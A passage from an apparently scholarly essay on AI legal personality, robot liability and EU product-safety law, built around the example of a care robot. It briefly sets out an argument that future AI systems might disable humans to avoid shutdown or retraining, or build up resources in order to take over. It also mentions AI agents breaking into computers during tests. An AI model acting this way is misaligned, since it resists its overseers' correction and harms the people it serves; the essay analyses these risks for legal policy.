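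Pagallo recommended experiments rather than copying Rome, and pointed to Japan's special zones for testing robots. One such zone, at Tsukuba, opened in 2011 to test how safety and tax rules might apply to them. Pagallo is right that the effect of a fund on safety is partly an empirical question. An experiment could show how often losses from accidents exceed the fund. It could show little about how manufacturers would behave if a permanent law limited their liability, because a firm in a trial has a strong reason to be unusually careful.

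### How the EU dropped the idea

On 25 April 2018 the Commission published its plans for AI in Europe. Pagallo notes that the document promised ethical guidelines and guidance on the product liability directive but did not mention electronic personality. The open letter is unlikely to have caused the omission, because it had appeared only two weeks earlier, when the Commission's text must have been nearly finished. Commission officials had already had Nevejans's study and the Economic and Social Committee's opinion for about a year.

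In November 2019, an expert group that the Commission had appointed to study liability for new technologies argued against electronic personality as a way to handle liability. Its members, mostly law professors, concluded that harm caused by even fully autonomous technology could generally be traced to risks that existing persons had created. Where it could not, they preferred new duties for existing persons to a new kind of person. They added that an electronic person would need its own assets, which would in effect limit liability to those assets. Victims would then try to reach the people behind it, and courts would have to decide when to pierce the "electronic veil". The group considered only liability and took no position on whether company law might one day allow an AI system to sit on a board of directors.

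Parliament abandoned the idea on 20 October 2020, in a resolution on liability for AI. The rapporteur, Axel Voss, had proposed amendments to Delvaux's draft in 2016. Members wrote that damage involving AI was nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with a system, and that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". The expert group had used almost the same words, and Parliament listed the group's report among the documents it had taken into account. This borrowing is better documented than any influence on Delvaux's proposal, because she never named its source. In a second resolution that day, on intellectual property, members also rejected legal personality for AI as a way to handle machine-created works, partly because it might discourage human authors.

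The AI Act does not mention electronic personality either. It places its duties on providers, deployers and others, who must be humans, companies or public bodies. The Commission also left the idea out of its 2022 proposals on liability, where it would have belonged. By 2022 no EU institution was asking for it. The Act's omission would be weak evidence of a rejection on its own, because the Act is mainly about safety before sale. The omission from the liability proposals is stronger evidence, because those proposals dealt with who owes compensation.

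### American states forbid it

Legislators in the United States have gone further and banned personality for AI before anyone with the power to grant it had proposed doing so. Their bans grew out of a dispute about animals and nature. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes how Representative Tammy Nichols of Idaho warned colleagues in 2022 about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Under the resulting law, the Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status*, "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" shall not be granted personhood. The law also protects companies and other bodies that the state already recognised.

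Utah followed with a longer list in the Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024), which bars courts, legislative bodies and rule-making agencies from granting or recognising legal personhood in any of eleven categories, including AI, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The statute defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or those of "a person other than an individual", so it rules out both human rights for robots and the company-like legal device that Bertolini described.

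North Dakota's 2023 law is milder. An early version would have declared individuals' rights superior to those of AI, animals and corporations, and barred all three from personhood, with an exception for existing companies. The version that passed only excludes AI from the general definition of "person" in the state's statutes. As Liebman points out, this is a rule for interpreting statutes and does not forbid anyone to grant personhood.

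Tennessee has adopted a similar definition. The sponsors' announcement of the bill, Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), mentioned robots appointed as chief executives and chatbots standing for election. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records that the bill became Public Chapter 781 in April, although Tony Rost's essay in The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), still listed it as pending in June.

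| State | Effect of the text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Forbids granting personhood to AI | In force since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Excludes AI from "person" in state statutes | In force since 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids public bodies to grant or recognise personhood in AI | In force since May 2024, challenged in court |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from "person" in state statutes | Enacted April 2026 |
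| Oklahoma | Would forbid personhood for AI | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate in 2026 |
| Ohio | Would declare AI nonsentient and forbid personhood | Pending in June 2026 |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Would forbid personhood for Utah's eleven categories | Pending in June 2026 |

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights organisation, has challenged the Utah law in court. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), it argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional. According to The Regulatory Review, the challenge relies on the separation of powers, the principle that a legislature may not take over the work of the courts, and the case was still pending in June 2026. A ruling might concern only the rights of animals and still decide whether the ban on AI personality survives.

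Some sponsors had reasons similar to those of Bryson and colleagues. Cody Maynard's bill in Oklahoma would have prevented people from using AI to "avoid accountability", according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026). The House passed the bill by 94 votes to 2, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that it and Maynard's two other AI bills got no further than the Senate. There is no sign that Maynard had read the scholarship, and legislators could easily have come to worry on their own that firms would blame their software.

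A ban on personality is also an incomplete answer to that worry. It prevents a court from ordering the robot to pay, but does not determine which human or company should pay instead. It also does not affect a route that the law professor Shawn Bayern has described, in which the founders of an American limited liability company bind it to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw. The program then effectively controls a legal person, the company, without being one itself. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey, who wants Idaho to repeal its ban because the ban conflicts with the legal personality of such autonomous companies.

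In the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, Representative Thaddeus Claggett proposes to declare AI systems nonsentient, meaning incapable of feeling, and to bar them from personhood. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, Claggett appealed to the belief that humans are made in God's image, according to The Regulatory Review. The directors of the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, a research group, object in News From The States that the bill would settle a metaphysical question by statute. They note that it would also outlaw marriage between humans and AI.

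Rost similarly complains that none of the state laws or bills requires legislators to look at the question again. In a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost suggests that a ban could expire after ten years unless legislators renew it, or that a new assessment by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, could trigger a review. This is sensible for a law like Ohio's, which contains a factual claim that might prove false, but matters less for North Dakota's definition, which contains no such claim. Rost exaggerates in writing that these laws close the question permanently, because a legislature can repeal its own statutes at any time.

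### New reasons for legal status

Scholars have returned to the subject with more capable systems in mind. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems*, judge the options by whether the law as a whole would remain consistent. They accept that the law can adequately treat current AI systems as objects, but doubt that this will remain true for advanced humanoid ones. People may want to marry a companion robot, leave it an inheritance or set it free, none of which the law allows with an object.

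Alexander and colleagues distinguish sharply between two kinds of legal person. The law creates companies and can abolish them, but it merely recognises human beings, whose basic rights rest on facts about them. They place rivers in the first group because the legal person is really an organisation of people with duties towards the river, not the water itself, which a parliament cannot abolish. They expect company-type personality to solve some problems with future AI and create others. For some advanced systems, they tentatively prefer the second kind, with rights such as due process and freedom from slavery.

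This reverses Bertolini's 2017 position. He was willing to consider the company model but ruled out personality based on a robot's nature. Alexander and colleagues have a point that a company-like status would poorly protect a being that could suffer, since a legislator could remove it at will. But their argument from consistency cannot show that any particular system is such a being. A court would still need the sort of evidence that Solum asked for, from the system's behaviour and the processes behind it. Without that evidence, a rule on inheritance could deal with the companion robot more simply, much as some American states already allow trusts for the care of pets.

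The lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose legal rights for AI for another reason, human safety. Their article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, in circulation since 2024, concerns future systems that can pursue long-term goals and whose goals conflict with those of humans. Under current law, humans may switch off or retrain such a system at any time. The system might therefore try to disable the humans first, and humans who expected this would have a reason to act even sooner. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

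A promise not to switch the system off would not help much, because humans could break it whenever that suited them. Salib and Goldstein therefore begin with the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. These rights let humans and AI systems trade, at first in small ways, to the benefit of both. An attack would end all future trade, so as long as each side expects to gain more from trading than from attacking, both have a reason to keep the peace, and neither has to trust the other's intentions.

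This proposal answers one part of the shield objection. Bryson and colleagues feared robots that could not be deterred, but a system that wants resources for its own plans has something to lose when a court awards damages against it. The proposal does less for the injured person, whose compensation still depends on how much the system owns, so rules on capital and insurance would be needed here too. A more serious danger is that property rights would give a system with hostile aims a lawful way to accumulate money, computing power and influence, and it could keep to its contracts until it was strong enough to win a conflict with humans. Salib and Goldstein recognise that trade keeps the peace only while humans have something worthwhile to offer. The rights they propose might therefore be most useful with moderately powerful systems and stop working with the most powerful ones.

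O'Keefe and colleagues avoid giving AI legal personality, and their law-following AI resembles Pagallo's agents. The developer would have to build the system so that it refuses to break the law for its user. Humans and companies would still pay compensation, as the Commission's experts wanted. The law would also influence the machine's behaviour through its design, whereas a fine on an electronic person would have come only after the accident.

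## Who pays for the damage: liability and insurance

If a robot cannot owe compensation, the cost of an accident falls on the manufacturer, owner, insurer or injured person. Since 2017, EU law has moved more of that cost onto manufacturers, though not in the way the European Parliament proposed.

Suppose a care home buys a robot to help patients out of bed. The robot learns from experience how fast to lift, and the manufacturer sends it software updates. Most patients on the robot's corridor are fairly strong and like to get up quickly, so over several months the robot becomes quicker with everyone. It then lifts a frail patient before her feet are flat on the floor. She falls and breaks a hip, and her treatment and extra care cost €80,000. The robot lifted slowly when the manufacturer sold it, and nobody at the care home noticed the change.

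### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a learning machine causes an accident, there is nobody to hold responsible. People normally answer for what they know about and can control. But the manufacturer or operator of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, and so bears neither moral responsibility nor legal liability for it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads the instructions in a conventional program, and a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some of its errors in use. Matthias concluded that society could either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot resolve.

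Karnow had made a similar point about foreseeability in 1996, but he also proposed a registry that would pay victims. Matthias left the problem open, and a large philosophical literature followed. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places the replies on a range from "fatalists", who think nothing can close the gap, to "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb whatever uncertainty remains. Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons. John Danaher wrote about a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a machine's act but find nobody who deserves it.

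*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) calls responsibility for intelligent machines a "nonproblem". It argues that American product liability law already makes manufacturers pay whether or not they deserve blame, and that the useful task is to design incentives that make machines safer.

This is a good answer to the legal half of Matthias's argument, in which he treats blame and payment as if they required the same conditions. The manufacturer could not have known that the robot would hurry this particular patient, but it did know that the robot's behaviour would change after the last test, and sold the robot anyway. A legislator can attach liability to that decision. The gap is more serious where the law requires fault, as in most criminal cases and in many claims against owners and users. If the patient has to prove that the care home was careless, she may well lose.

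### How scholars would divide the cost

Andrea Bertolini argued in a 2013 article, "Robots as Products", that robots are things made for a purpose, however much they learn. Only a machine free to choose its own goals would be different in kind, and no such machine was on the market. On this view, the manufacturer is liable for a defective robot as it would be for any other defective product. Bertolini was willing to change the rules for particular robots, such as prostheses, but for reasons of social policy and not because the machines were autonomous.

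In 2014, David Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor who had run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, thought that ordinary product liability could handle most accidents involving driverless cars. Accidents that no investigator could explain were harder, because the victim could not point to a defect. For these, Vladeck proposed making the manufacturer strictly liable, with no proof of a defect required, because the victim has done nothing wrong and the manufacturer can spread the cost over all its customers. For example, if care robots drop four patients in every 100,000 lifts and each fall costs €80,000, compensation adds €3.20 to the price of a lift. Vladeck also expected predictable compensation costs to be better for innovation than long lawsuits about causes.

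F. Patrick Hubbard, who had spoken at the first We Robot, largely defended existing American liability law. A claimant who alleges a bad design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury. The patient might point to a fixed maximum speed, or a sensor that checks for both feet on the floor. Hubbard thought this system balanced safety and innovation tolerably well. In his view, people who wanted to replace it with immunity for manufacturers or much stricter liability had not shown that it was failing.

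Ryan Abbott, a law professor and physician, worried that strict liability would penalise safe machines. Suppose that in every 100,000 lifts, human carers drop ten patients, three of them through carelessness, and a robot drops four. A care home with human staff pays for three falls. A strictly liable robot manufacturer pays for all four and adds the cost to the robot's price, so the care home may keep its human staff even though six more patients fall. In his 2018 article "The Reasonable Computer", Abbott proposed that if a manufacturer could show that its machine was safer than a reasonable person, it should be liable only for negligence. A court would judge the machine's act as if a human had done it. A reasonable carer would have waited for the patient's feet to reach the floor, so the manufacturer of a robot that did not wait would still pay. Once such machines became common, courts would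 start to judge humans by the machines' standard.

Abbott is right about the incentive, but strict liability for all falls in care homes, whether a person or a robot does the lifting, would remove it too. It would also compensate patients whose falls even a careful carer could not have prevented. Abbott's rule leaves those patients to bear their own losses so that others will be safer.

Another approach disregards fault and defects and places liability on whoever can best manage the risk. It goes back to the American scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that the law should place accident costs on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Palmerini and Bertolini published the chapter "Liability and Risk Management in Robotics" in 2016, the same year Delvaux offered Parliament a "risk management approach" as an alternative to strict liability. Her draft took so much from their earlier work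 that the idea probably came from them, although the phrase is common. Bertolini developed it in a study for the Legal Affairs Committee in July 2020. For each class of machine, the law would name one party whom the victim could always sue, and that party could later recover the money from others. For medical robots, Bertolini favoured the hospital. By the same reasoning, a patient injured by a robot in a care home would sue the home.

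Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, wanted AI to be regulated mainly through liability, ahead of the safety checks in the draft AI Act. Firms that expected to pay damages would have to know what data their systems had used and how to retrain them after a mistake. Kretschmer and colleagues would divide liability between developers and deployers according to where the harm came from. Liability for the care robot would be hard to divide this way, because the manufacturer chose the learning method and the care home supplied the patients it learned from.

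### Whether liability keeps useful robots off the market

RoboLaw's researchers feared that product liability would discourage companies from making prostheses and automated cars. In 2011 Calo had a similar worry about robots that anyone can program or modify, and proposed protecting their makers from claims over what users did with them, much as American law protects websites and gun manufacturers. They had little data on robots because hardly anyone had yet sued over one, so the usual evidence comes from other American industries.

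Small aircraft are the standard example of liability driving a manufacturer out of a market. Cessna stopped making its piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits, though a collapse in demand also contributed. In 1994 Congress barred most claims over planes more than eighteen years old, and Cessna resumed production.

The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found better evidence in medical implants. Around 1990, lawsuits over failed jaw implants reached the large chemical companies that had supplied the plastic. These companies earned very little from implants, and several stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices and found that implant inventors produced far fewer after the lawsuits. But they also found that innovation in medical devices fell after states passed laws limiting the liability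 of doctors and hospitals. Doctors worried about lawsuits apparently buy safer equipment, which gives inventors a reason to develop it.

The danger therefore depends on who is liable and for how much. A firm that sells a cheap sensor for an expensive care robot is in much the same position as the plastics suppliers, while the robot's manufacturer can include the cost of accidents in its price. European courts also award less than American juries, so the American results probably exaggerate the risk in Europe. In a 2020 survey for the Commission, 43 per cent of companies that did not yet use AI but planned to named liability as an external obstacle. The Commission used this figure to argue for clearer liability rules, not weaker ones.

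### A claim under the 1985 directive

Under the EU's original product liability directive, the patient claims against the manufacturer and must prove her injury, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and people don't expect a care robot to lift a patient whose feet are in the air. As with the hospital robot, her lawyer can also argue that leaving the robot free to learn this behavior was a design defect.

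The manufacturer has two strong defences. A producer is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, and this robot lifted slowly then. Under the development risk defence, a producer is also not liable if it shows that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Both defences depend on whether the defect is the fast lift, which the robot learned later, or the freedom to learn it, which the robot had from the start.

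The manufacturer holds most of the evidence. The patient needs the robot's logs and an expert to interpret them, and in many European countries a claimant has few ways to obtain an opponent's documents. When the Commission reviewed the directive in 2018, it found that courts rejected about half of the unsuccessful claims because the claimant had not proved the defect or its link to the damage.

The EU's Court of Justice had already made proof somewhat easier in 2015, when it ruled on pacemakers from a batch with an unusually high risk of failure. It held that a court could treat every pacemaker in the batch as defective without examining each one. The ruling might help the injured patient if other robots of the same model had also begun to hurry their patients, but it is little use if only this robot learned to do so.

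### What the Commission's experts proposed

The expert group that rejected electronic personality in November 2019 also proposed changes to liability law. The group thought that national laws already gave victims basic protection, but that the technology's complexity, its updates and learning, and its exposure to hacking could make claims unfairly difficult or expensive. Ryan Abbott was a member, but most of the others, such as the tort lawyer Bernhard Koch and Christiane Wendehorst, came from general private law.

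The group recommended that a producer should be liable for defects that appear after sale, as long as it still controls the product's updates, and that it should lose the development risk defence in such cases. The manufacturer would then have neither of its defences against the patient. The group also recommended that machines keep logs where appropriate. If the logs were missing, a court could presume the facts they would have shown.

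The group proposed strict liability for the operators of machines that move in public places and can do serious harm, such as driverless cars and drones. It defined the operator as the person who controls the risk and benefits from the machine, and distinguished a "frontend operator", who decides on the machine's use, from a "backend operator", who provides its data and continuing support. The group doubted that strict liability suited surgical or industrial robots in confined places, where only a few people are at risk and other rules, such as contract law, already protect them. The care robot is closer to these than to a car, since the patient or her family has a contract with the home.

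One of the experts' recommendations is close to Abbott's own work. They recommended that an operator who uses a machine in place of a human helper be liable for it as an employer is for staff. A court would judge the machine by the standard for humans until machines did better than humans, and after that by the standard of comparable machines. Abbott was a member of the group and probably influenced this recommendation, though any tort lawyer who started from employers' liability might have reached the same rule. The recommendation did not become EU law.

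### Parliament's proposal of October 2020

In October 2020 Parliament took up the distinction between frontend and backend operators from the group's report. Members voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a regulation on claims against operators of AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). Members thought the 1985 directive had worked well for thirty years and should be revised rather than replaced. Axel Voss, the rapporteur, attached a complete draft regulation.

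The main rule, as CMS's *Regulating high-risk AI* describes it, would make operators of high-risk systems strictly liable for harm to life, health and property. A list would determine which systems were high-risk. If care robots were on it, the patient would have to prove only that the robot's operation injured her. The care home could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful or that the robot had acted autonomously, and its compulsory insurance would pay the €80,000. The home or its insurer could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

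In return, operators would owe at most €2 million for deaths and injuries from one operation of a system and €1 million for damage to property and certain financial losses. Compensation for one patient's hip would be far below the limit. But if the same operation injured several people whose losses came to €4 million, each would receive half of what they had lost. The limit would make the risk easier to insure, but victims of the worst accidents would not be fully compensated.

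If care robots were not on the list, the care home would be liable unless it could prove it was not at fault. It would have to show, for instance, that it chose a suitable robot, monitored it and installed updates. A home where nobody noticed months of faster lifting would struggle to show this. The rule for unlisted systems would therefore help the patient almost as much as strict liability.

### The Commission's AI Liability Directive

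On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed a revised product liability directive and a new AI Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive was meant to make it easier for victims to prove claims based on fault, but it did not adopt the strict liability for operators that Parliament had proposed.

A court could order the manufacturer or the care home to disclose the evidence it had about a high-risk system if the patient presented a plausible claim and had made reasonable efforts to get the evidence herself. If the defendant refused, the court would presume that it had broken the duty in question.

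The Commission also proposed a presumption of causation. Suppose the manufacturer's instructions require a monthly check of the robot's lifting speed, and the care home has skipped the check since spring. The patient must prove this breach, show that it is reasonably likely to have influenced how the robot lifted her, and prove that the lift caused her fall. The court then presumes that the skipped checks led to the fast lift, unless the home proves otherwise. The patient does not need an engineer to reconstruct what the robot would have learned if somebody had checked it.

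But the presumption would have arisen only if someone had breached a duty. If the home had carried out every check and the manufacturer had met all its duties, the patient's fault-based claim would have failed. The AI Liability Directive would thus have narrowed the responsibility gap only where somebody was at fault. For an accident without fault, the patient would have depended on product liability.

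### The 2024 Product Liability Directive

The European Union did revise its product liability law, in October 2024, with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). Software now counts as a product, whether it is built into a robot or downloaded. Digital files for 3D printers count too, so European law no longer has the gap that Calo found in American law.

When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. This is almost a direct answer to Matthias, who argued that the manufacturer could not be liable because of this unpredictability. The manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after sale if it comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within its control. The Commission's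 experts had recommended much the same, and the Commission drew on their report. The influence therefore came through tort lawyers the Commission had appointed, with Abbott as a link to robot law.

The patient still has to prove a defect, her damage and the link between them, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. But she can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court will presume a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Her lawyer would argue that lifting a patient with her feet off the floor is such a malfunction. According to Covington (2025), if the case is still too technically difficult, the court may presume the defect, the causal link or both once she shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of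 these presumptions.

She can claim for psychological harm as well as for her hip. The manufacturer's liability has no upper limit, and the old rule excluding the first €500 of property damage is gone. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can usually claim from the importer. The care home would be liable under the directive only in special cases. According to the European Parliament's summary, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Installing another company's lifting software might make the home a manufacturer, but merely letting the robot learn would not.

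| Rules | Who would pay the patient | What she would have to prove | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 directive | Manufacturer | Injury, defect and causal link | Applies to products sold before the new rules |
| Parliament's 2020 proposal, listed systems | Care home, through compulsory insurance | Injury and that the robot's operation caused it | Never became law |
| 2022 AI Liability Directive | Care home or manufacturer, if at fault | Breach of a duty, its likely influence on the lift, and that the lift caused the injury | Withdrawn in 2025 |
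| 2024 directive | Manufacturer, or importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU | Injury, defect and causal link, with disclosure and presumptions to help | Applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026 |

### Which countries are ready

The directive's original text applied the new rules to products marketed after 9 December 2026, but a correction published in May 2026 changed the date to 8 December, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes. Robots marketed on or before that date stay under the old directive, so courts will apply both directives for years.

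The deadline for national laws is 9 December. Hungary passed one in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's parliament passed its law in October, in time for it to apply from the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith counted eleven other countries with draft laws, with Slovakia and the Netherlands the most advanced. Seven more, including France, Ireland and Austria, had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Austria has since published a draft, but Januschewsky (2026) complained in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December.

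A delay matters to victims because a directive does not in itself give one private party rights against another. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't ignore what that law plainly says. A patient there might therefore be unable to rely on a presumption of defect, even though the robot that injured her was new.

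The national laws will also differ where the directive allows it. According to Covington, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and at least six other countries are keeping the development risk defence, while Finland still does not allow it. This difference could decide the patient's case. A German manufacturer may argue that no test known at the time of sale would have revealed what the robot was going to learn, an argument not available in Finland. The argument is far from certain to succeed in Germany, because an engineer could have tested a robot on strong patients for a few months and watched its speed. Finland and Sweden also propose easier conditions for claimants who face technical difficulties, but Reed Smith questions whether the directive permits this.

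### Why the AI Liability Directive failed

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Soares quotes Commissioner Jozef Síkela, who told Parliament in October 2026 that the Commission had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council". Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Both explanations can be true, because a Commission with new priorities had little reason to keep pursuing a directive that was stuck on governments' reluctance.

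Voss, who was again Parliament's rapporteur, immediately called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. Consumer organisations also protested. Voss belongs to the centre-right, but in the debate of October 2026 the demand for new liability rules came mainly from Socialists and Greens. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, asked for the directive to be reinstated, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules.

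Kokalari's reply doesn't address compensation. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for Parliament, told Tech Policy Press that a fine can punish a company without paying its victims anything. Síkela made a better argument, that the revised product liability rules meet part of the need for compensation. They meet most of that need for the patient with the broken hip, because she can obtain evidence from the manufacturer, rely on legal presumptions in her favour, and win without proving that the manufacturer was at fault.

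Other people are less well protected. The 2024 directive does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A job applicant also has no claim under the directive if a program rejects her because of her ethnic origin. Victims who want to sue a user, such as the care home that skipped its checks, must rely on national law and prove fault and causation without the help the Commission proposed in 2022.

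The directive covers products already on the market or in service, so it may also exclude harm from a system that is still in testing. This became a political issue after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests in 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, says that such incidents led several members of Parliament, including Voss, to speak of gaps in the law.

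### What happened to insurance and funds

Compulsory insurance and compensation funds had more support among robot law scholars than electronic personality did. RoboLaw's researchers had suggested insurance and a fund to the Legal Affairs Committee, and the 2017 resolution included both as options, with the fund meant for damage that no policy covered. The committee's members knew RoboLaw's work, but they could also have found this combination in their stated model, motor insurance, where a national fund pays the victims of uninsured drivers.

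In 2019 the Commission's experts narrowed the idea. They recommended compulsory insurance only for machines that expose the public to a greater risk, and funds mainly for people harmed by uninsured or unidentified machines. A year later Parliament kept compulsory insurance for high-risk systems but rejected an EU fund that would use public money to fill gaps in cover. It allowed for temporary national funds after exceptional accidents.

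In 2022 the Commission dropped the insurance duty and proposed no fund. Its proposed AI Liability Directive called for a review five years after taking effect, which would have considered whether some operators should be strictly liable and have to insure themselves. The Commission later withdrew the proposal, including the review. A duty to insure works only if insurers are willing to sell the policies, and they had opposed a general duty. Insurance Europe, their trade association, argued that companies had too few past claims to set premiums for AI, and that the risks differed too much from one system to another. Karnow's registry of 1996 had faced the same difficulty, since nobody knew how to price a program's intelligence.

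The 2024 directive does not require manufacturers to insure themselves either. Driverless cars need insurance only because all cars do. If the care robot's manufacturer is bankrupt by the time the patient wins her case, the directive allows, but does not require, her country to compensate her through a national scheme, preferably one that uses no public money.

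## Why the Commission chose product-safety law for the AI Act

Parliament's 2017 request was mainly about who should pay when a robot causes damage. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is mainly about what developers must do before they sell an AI system, and a person injured by such a system cannot claim compensation under it. The Commission moved from liability to pre-sale requirements in several steps, mostly for practical reasons that had little to do with robot law.

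### The Commission's reply in 2017

The Commission sent its formal reply, which Parltrack lists as SP(2017)310, on 16 May 2017, three months after the vote. A summary in the National Law Review mentions changes to product liability and safety rules, certification and insurance schemes for driverless cars, and research funding. It also describes the resolution as "based on" RoboLaw's reports. That overstates the connection, since Parliament had ignored the project's advice against a single law for robots. The Commission never proposed the robotics directive that Parliament wanted.

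One speaker responded to the European Parliament's request for a liability law by saying that the EU already had laws on robots, and listed the rules on machinery, general product safety, medical devices and civil aviation. This was an odd response to a request about compensation, because those laws are mostly about preventing accidents. But anyone in Brussels who looked for existing EU law on robots would have found the same rules.

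Parliament's own request also included some elements of product-safety law. Parliament wanted the directive to rest on Article 114 of the EU treaty, the usual basis for product rules. It also wanted robots that had passed their tests in one member state to be allowed into the others, with effective supervision of the market. One committee's draft opinion stated that robots should be subject to product-safety and consumer protection rules.

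*New laws needed for robots* (Mańko, 2017), a note for Parliament's research service, names liability and ethics as the resolution's main subjects. In 2018 the Commission assigned the two subjects to separate groups. The expert group on liability later rejected electronic personality, and the ethics group wrote guidelines that became the basis of the AI Act's main requirements.

### How product-safety law works

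EU product law used to consist largely of detailed technical specifications. In 1985, the EU introduced the New Approach, under which legislators set only broad "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards bodies. A 2008 reform harmonised the procedures. More than twenty sectors now follow them, including toys and medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the staff paper that accompanied the draft AI Act.

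Suppose a company wants to sell the care robot that helps patients out of bed. The law requires the robot to be safe for the people it lifts. The company could work out for itself what that means, but it will normally follow a European standard, which might set the maximum speed or force a robot may use on a person. If the EU has officially recognised the standard, the authorities presume that a robot built to it meets the legal requirement.

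The company then carries out a conformity assessment, testing the robot against the requirements and collecting the evidence in a technical file. For many products the manufacturer does this alone, but for some riskier ones an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, must check the work. After signing a declaration and putting the CE mark on the robot, the company may sell it throughout the EU. National market surveillance authorities can later inspect robots on sale and order the company to correct or recall them.

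This procedure suits products that do not change after sale. The care robot would have passed because it lifted slowly when it was new. Commission officials wrote that safety law had no specific provisions for products that evolve in use, and that nobody had settled how much a learning system could change before it needed a fresh assessment.

Bertolini and Palmerini's 2014 advice to Parliament had also combined technical standards with a separate system of compensation. But the New Approach was nearly thirty years old by then, and Commission officials administered it every day, so they did not need that advice to think of it.

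### The High-Level Expert Group

The Commission published its AI strategy in April 2018 and appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June. The group's 52 members came from companies, universities and campaigning organisations. They revised their draft ethics guidelines in response to more than 500 comments and published the final version in April 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements for "trustworthy AI" but did not cover compliance with existing law.

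Two years later the Commission turned much of this voluntary text into legal duties. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* (2021), which introduces the draft AI Act, states that the requirements for high-risk systems were "derived from" the group's guidelines. The table compares the requirements with the guidelines.

| Expert Group's guidelines, 2019 | Nearest requirement for high-risk systems in the 2021 draft |
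|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, accuracy and security |
| Privacy and data governance | Data governance, with privacy left to data protection law |
| Transparency | Information for users |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Covered mainly through the quality of the data |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None, apart from voluntary codes of conduct |
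| Accountability | Documentation and record-keeping |

The choice of product-safety law affected which parts of the ethics guidelines became law. The requirements the Act kept most fully are those a manufacturer can build into a product and document. A company can show an inspector a stop button or a log, but it would struggle to certify that its product is good for society.

Three of the Expert Group's 52 members had worked on robot law or ethics, though the group included none of We Robot's founders and neither Palmerini nor Bertolini. Eric Hilgendorf, a criminal lawyer, heads the robot law centre in Würzburg that helped to develop the 2012 suggestion for a green paper. Nicolas Petit, a law professor then at Liège, had written about how to regulate robots, and Aimee van Wynsberghe was known for work on the ethics of care robots. They could have influenced the text, but nothing in the seven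 requirements is distinctive enough to attribute to them.

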